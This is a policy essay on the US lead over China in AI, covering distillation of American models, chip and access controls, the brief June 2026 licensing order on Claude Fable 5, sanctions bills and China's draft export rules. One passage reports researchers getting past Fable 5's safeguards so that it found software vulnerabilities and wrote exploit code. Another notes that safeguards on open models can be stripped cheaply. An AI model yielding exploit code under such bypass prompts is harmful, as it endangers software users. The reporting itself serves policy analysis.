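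But widespread adoption also needs chips. Heim argues in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that comparing the best models misses the American advantage in total computing power, which determines how much AI a country can use. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that China's shortage of compute also limits its ability to provide AI services abroad. Releasing open weights partly gets around the shortage. Moonshot, for example, gains users and influence when foreign companies run Kimi on their own chips.

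For ordinary business, good-enough models probably matter more than a lead of several months, at least once an open model can do the job reliably. Frontier models are worth more in work where a small improvement is very valuable, such as finding software flaws or designing chips, and in fields where no cheaper model yet succeeds.

### Whether valuing a lead feeds a race

Some critics say that treating a lead as valuable makes AI more dangerous. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief that whoever first builds human-level AI wins. If both governments believe this, each has a reason to hurry and to see the other's caution as an opportunity. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead should cover, how long it should last, and how China would react to an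 overwhelming American advantage. He also finds Amodei's argument contradictory, because if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances, nobody should assume that the United States will still control it.

Anthropic answers that a close race is more dangerous than a clear lead. When rivals are level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic therefore wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, and thinks China would be more willing to discuss safety if it were well behind. A lead of that size would let the leader slow down for much longer than today's lead would. In the example above, a leader moving at half speed would keep a 12-month lead for two years against an independent follower, and for three years if half the follower's progress depended on the leader.

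A lead of several months gives American companies time to be careful only if they use it to slow down, and so far competition among them has given them a strong reason not to. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are much closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals, so a company that slowed down alone would lose its position to another American company long before a Chinese one caught up. They would have to slow down together, which is why Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants coordination and legislation.

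A lead also makes the motives of the companies involved harder to judge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it, and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf supports regulation but doesn't want the industry to police itself. Amodei acknowledges a tension in Anthropic's strategy, since leading helps the company spread good safety practices but "also accelerates the field".

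Anthropic's claim about Chinese willingness to negotiate is also uncertain. A government that is far behind might seek an agreement to limit its rival, or it might refuse to accept permanent inferiority and spend more on catching up. Verifiable limits would reduce this problem because neither side would have to trust the other's intentions. Amodei includes such an agreement in his plan but warns that compliance would be hard to check.

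## What controls on access can achieve under each reading

The United States can try to lengthen its lead by limiting China's supply of chips, restricting who may use American models, or punishing distillation. Each measure blocks a different way of catching up, so its value depends on which ways Chinese developers rely on. The table gives estimates of how much each measure would add to the lag. Distillation has saved Chinese developers about one month if they catch up mostly through independent work, and about four months, the upper end of the plausible range, if they catch up mostly through distillation.

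| Control | Catch-up mostly independent | Catch-up mostly distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chips and rented compute | About 3 months for each halving of China's supply | Up to 3 months for each halving, minus what developers recover by collecting more answers |
| Limits on who may use American models | Almost nothing, and American companies lose customers | About as long as the best models stay closed to outsiders |
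| Penalties for distillation | A month at most | About 2 months if they halve the benefit, 4 if they end it |

American officials who call distillation the core of Chinese strategy would expect larger numbers in the right-hand column.

### Chips and rented compute

In the lag model, halving the follower's compute adds 3.3 months to its lag, regardless of where it gets its methods. A developer that works independently then has to run fewer experiments or train smaller models, while one that distills can compensate with answers collected from American models. If those answers double what it gets out of each chip, they offset the loss of half its chips. Chip limits therefore work better when Chinese developers can't query American models.

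*AI Distillation Attacks*, from the American AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that distillers also need advanced chips to make use of what they collect. They do need chips for the pre-training before distillation and the reinforcement learning after it, and chip limits slow both, but they need very few to train on the collected text. On the cautious estimate, even Alibaba's collection was only about 1% of the size of a pre-training data set. The compute needed to train a given model rises roughly in line with the number of tokens, so no realistic chip limit would stop Alibaba from using its collection.

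The White House has loosened controls on chip exports, while Congress has moved to tighten them. In January 2026 the Trump administration began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, as Just Security notes. On 8 December AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report, said the House had added three bills restricting exports of chips and chipmaking machines to its annual defence bill. Both parties supported the measures, and Congress was on track to pass them within days.

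As Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) described it in February, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for two years. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, opposed the bill. The government already restricts Blackwell sales, so the ban would mainly stop a president from trading those restrictions away in negotiations. Legislation on chipmaking machines could matter more over time, because China can't yet make enough advanced chips. A proposal described by the Washington think tank FDD (2026) in April would stop American companies from selling or servicing advanced tools for Chinese-controlled chip factories and bring Dutch and Japanese rules into line.

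### The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5

The US government's broadest attempt to control the use of a model lasted 18 days and was unrelated to distillation. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

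Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests were right, the order denied foreigners an ability that a Chinese model already offered.

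On 26 June Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. On 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again the next day.

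The shutdown also makes it harder to believe the American agencies' claim that Moonshot used Fable 5's data to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced the model 37 days after Fable 5's release, but Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 of those days, which left Moonshot about 18 days to collect answers from it. Moonshot could still have used some of those answers in the last stage of training.

Anthropic already refuses to sell Claude in China, so it would lose few lawful Chinese customers by checking identities more strictly. But customers elsewhere would have to prove who they are and might worry about suddenly losing access. Stricter checks would stop some of the resellers that supply distillers, but Chinese developers could still use stolen accounts or buy records of other people's conversations.

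Restricted release is more effective because it leaves distillers with far fewer accounts to exploit. If a company offers a model only to trusted partners for the first three months, large-scale distillation of that model starts about three months later than it otherwise would. The company's other customers also have to wait, and they may switch to an American rival that releases an equally good model sooner. A Chinese developer that doesn't rely on distillation would lose little except the use of the model as a programming assistant.

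### Whether a model's answer is an export

The June order exposed a gap in American export law. The Export Administration Regulations restrict the "release" of controlled technology or source code to foreigners, even inside the United States. But a Fable 5 user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology.

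If Commerce argued that distillation makes access equivalent to release, the regulations' treatment of ordinary software would weaken its case. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export under the regulations. Mayer Brown points out that BIS, which runs the export controls, also said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the bureau lacks it.

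The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a single answer from a model might count as controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item. This test could cover instructions for building a restricted weapon part, but it would be much harder to apply to the programming solutions and mathematical reasoning that distillers mostly collect.

On 23 June an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so the court had no immediate need to rule. The November rule on rented compute is easier to defend in court because it requires a licence to supply the chips, which are clearly goods that BIS can control.

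### Penalties for distillation

The White House's April memo promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate and explore ways to hold distillers accountable. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) compared these steps to the ineffective ones the government took during two decades of Chinese intellectual property theft. IAPS noted that the memo did not specify how anyone would be punished.

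Two bills would provide penalties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved one of them, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, by 43 votes to 0 in April. Under this bill, the Commerce Department would identify distillers, and a committee of officials would vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. The president could also impose financial sanctions.

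On 5 August, the Republican senator Bill Hagerty and the Democrat Andy Kim introduced a stricter bill, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act. Kim said he wanted to keep "as large a lead as possible" (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026). The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to identify distillers and the resellers that help them, and another 30 to put them on the Entity List. The president would have to freeze their American assets unless he certified to Congress that a waiver was in the national interest.

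The BLADE Act covers anyone who evades access restrictions, uses false credentials or breaks terms of service to extract a closed model's capabilities for training another model. Officials could infer that purpose from the volume and timing of requests and from coordination between accounts, much as Anthropic does. The Act doesn't require proof that distillation improved a Chinese model, which only the model's developer could supply.

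The U.S. Senate sent the bill to its Banking Committee the day it was introduced, and the official record showed no further action by late November. The government could put distillers on the Entity List without a new law, but *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that it had not done so by mid-October.

Z.ai's history suggests that putting a company on the Entity List would achieve little by itself. BIS listed Z.ai in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. According to Anthropic, Z.ai later distilled Claude, and its GLM-5.3 became one of the best open models at hacking. The listing restricts what American suppliers can sell to Z.ai, but it doesn't stop a reseller from opening accounts. Companies can also evade a listing by creating new subsidiaries, sometimes within weeks.

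Just Security therefore proposes raising the pressure in stages. The government would start with the Entity List, then bar American cloud companies from supplying training compute and sanction the people who run the campaigns. It would freeze the developers' assets only if the campaigns continued. Such sanctions would threaten Alibaba, which has a large international business, much more than a startup that earns most of its money in China.

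Trade-secret law is a weaker tool. A court would have to decide whether answers that a company sells to the public can be trade secrets. Prosecutors could more easily argue that distillers used false credentials to gain unauthorised access, but they would struggle to bring defendants from China to trial. IAPS wants Congress to declare that model extraction is trade-secret theft, which would let the government use an existing sanctions law.

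Sharing intelligence between companies costs the least. Chinese developers turned to Gemini when Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences, so a shared list of suspicious accounts and payment details would be more useful than three separate ones. IAPS warns that antitrust and privacy law may discourage such cooperation, and that the House bill doesn't address this.

### China's draft export controls

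China is also preparing to control more of its own technology exports. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI, and took comments until 15 November. In the meantime, companies have to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or pass control of it to a foreign owner.

Under the draft, the core technology of a large model needs an export licence if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten. 荣 (2026) points out in a Chinese magazine article, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, that Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold but is exempt because its weights are already public. ERNIE 5.0, a closed model from the search company Baidu, doesn't qualify for that exemption. No Chinese model was in the top ten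 on the Artificial Analysis index in early December, so the ranking test would have applied to none of them if officials had used that index.

The spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that the controls wouldn't cover access through an API, a website or an app, which is the kind of access that Lutnick tried to restrict in June. Running a controlled model on servers abroad would need a licence, while companies that publish their technology as open source would get automatic approval. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

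The draft would therefore change little for foreign users at first. But once every major release passes through a government register, Beijing could delay or refuse the ones it considers too valuable or dangerous. That would hurt American companies that build products on Chinese models. It would also reduce the supply of new open-weight models with strong hacking capabilities, whose release American policy has no direct way to stop.

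### The case for tighter controls

Distillation costs little, and the companies that do it have so far faced hardly any penalty beyond losing accounts. Technical defences alone are unlikely to deter them, because only a government can threaten a developer's assets, suppliers and foreign business.

Chip limits are useful however much distillation contributes to Chinese progress, which nobody knows. Penalties for distillation are also fairly low-risk. They could recover several months of the American lead if distillation contributes a lot, and if it contributes little, penalties aimed at a few companies do less harm than a ban on foreign users. Broad limits on who may use American models are the worst choice, because they are expensive and help only if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying.

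Cutting off Chinese developers' overseas compute and limiting distillation would probably still leave the lead shorter than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic wants. Losing all overseas compute would add about two months to the average lead of 6.2 months. Halving the benefit of distillation would add another half a month to two months, for a total of about nine to ten. The lead would reach 12 months only if distillation also stopped completely and had been saving Chinese developers four months. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also asked for tighter export controls.

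### Objections and replies

Enforcement is difficult. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) estimates that $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws. Supporters of the controls can fairly reply that even leaky controls raise costs, as the high price of smuggled servers shows. This argument is stronger for chips than for distillation. A developer that loses half its collected answers may keep most of their benefit, since a few thousand well-chosen examples can teach a narrow skill, whereas losing half its chips would halve its computing power.

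Controls can also hurt researchers and allies. The June order cut off users in friendly countries over a problem that Anthropic fixed in less than three weeks. The BLADE Act is narrower, since it permits any training that a model's owner has authorised and protects services that help people in China reach the open internet. But its definition of a "person of concern" includes any foreigner who conducts a model extraction attack. A European student who trained a small model on Claude's answers, in breach of Anthropic's terms, could qualify and face mandatory sanctions. Congress could fix this by limiting the penalties to large campaigns or to organisations from listed countries.

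Controls may push China towards self-sufficiency in models as well as chips. Developers that lose access to American models' answers would build up their own sources of data, so controls on distillation may delay them for only a few years. That delay would still be worthwhile if defenders used it to fix flaws in software, or if the next few years matter most. And if Chinese progress is already mostly independent, controls can do little to make it more so.

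No control can recall weights that are already public. In a November report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) said that anyone could strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model for a few thousand dollars. It also cited public reports that a hacker had used a Chinese tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean financial institutions. Sanctions wouldn't have prevented that attack, because controls can affect only later models.

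The committees also want the United States to build competitive open-weight models, so that American companies stop relying on Chinese ones. This would reduce demand for Kimi and GLM, but it could undermine the controls on distillation. If an American company published a model close to the frontier, Chinese developers could download it and generate as many answers and reasoning traces as they liked, without needing fake accounts. A somewhat weaker open model would help Chinese developers less but would win fewer customers from Moonshot.

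Tougher measures invite retaliation. Just Security says restricting critical minerals is Beijing's most consequential option, because the United States can separate very little of its own heavy rare earths, which many high-technology products need. It recommends telling Chinese companies in advance what they would have to do to get each penalty lifted, such as ending their campaigns and dismantling their account networks.

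### A negotiated limit

An agreement between the United States and China could slow both countries, while controls on access slow only one. After President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to begin talks on AI, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). China's commerce ministry has also called for cooperation against the uncontrolled spread of AI.

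If Chinese developers advance mostly by themselves, restricting American models can't slow them, and an agreed limit on training is the main alternative to tighter chip controls. If they depend heavily on copying, the United States can slow them by withholding its models and has less reason to make concessions. In either case, a general limit on training would be hard to verify, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are doing. A promise to stop distillation would be easier to check, since American companies can watch their own traffic, although resellers would make it hard to prove who broke it.

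Negotiations can weaken existing controls too. As part of its trade truce with China, the United States suspended until November 2026 a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies. Uren suspects the White House left chips out of its April memo to avoid disrupting a planned meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi.

A narrower agreement on hacking skills may be more realistic, because both governments have tried to control them. The June order responded to Fable 5's ability to find and exploit software flaws. China's draft would ban exports of technology for writing malicious code with AI and would require licences for AI-assisted searches for vulnerabilities. The two governments could agree to make developers wait a fixed period before publishing the weights of a model that is good at finding flaws, so that software makers can repair them first. Z.ai has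 already delayed one release for this reason, and outsiders could check compliance from the publication date.
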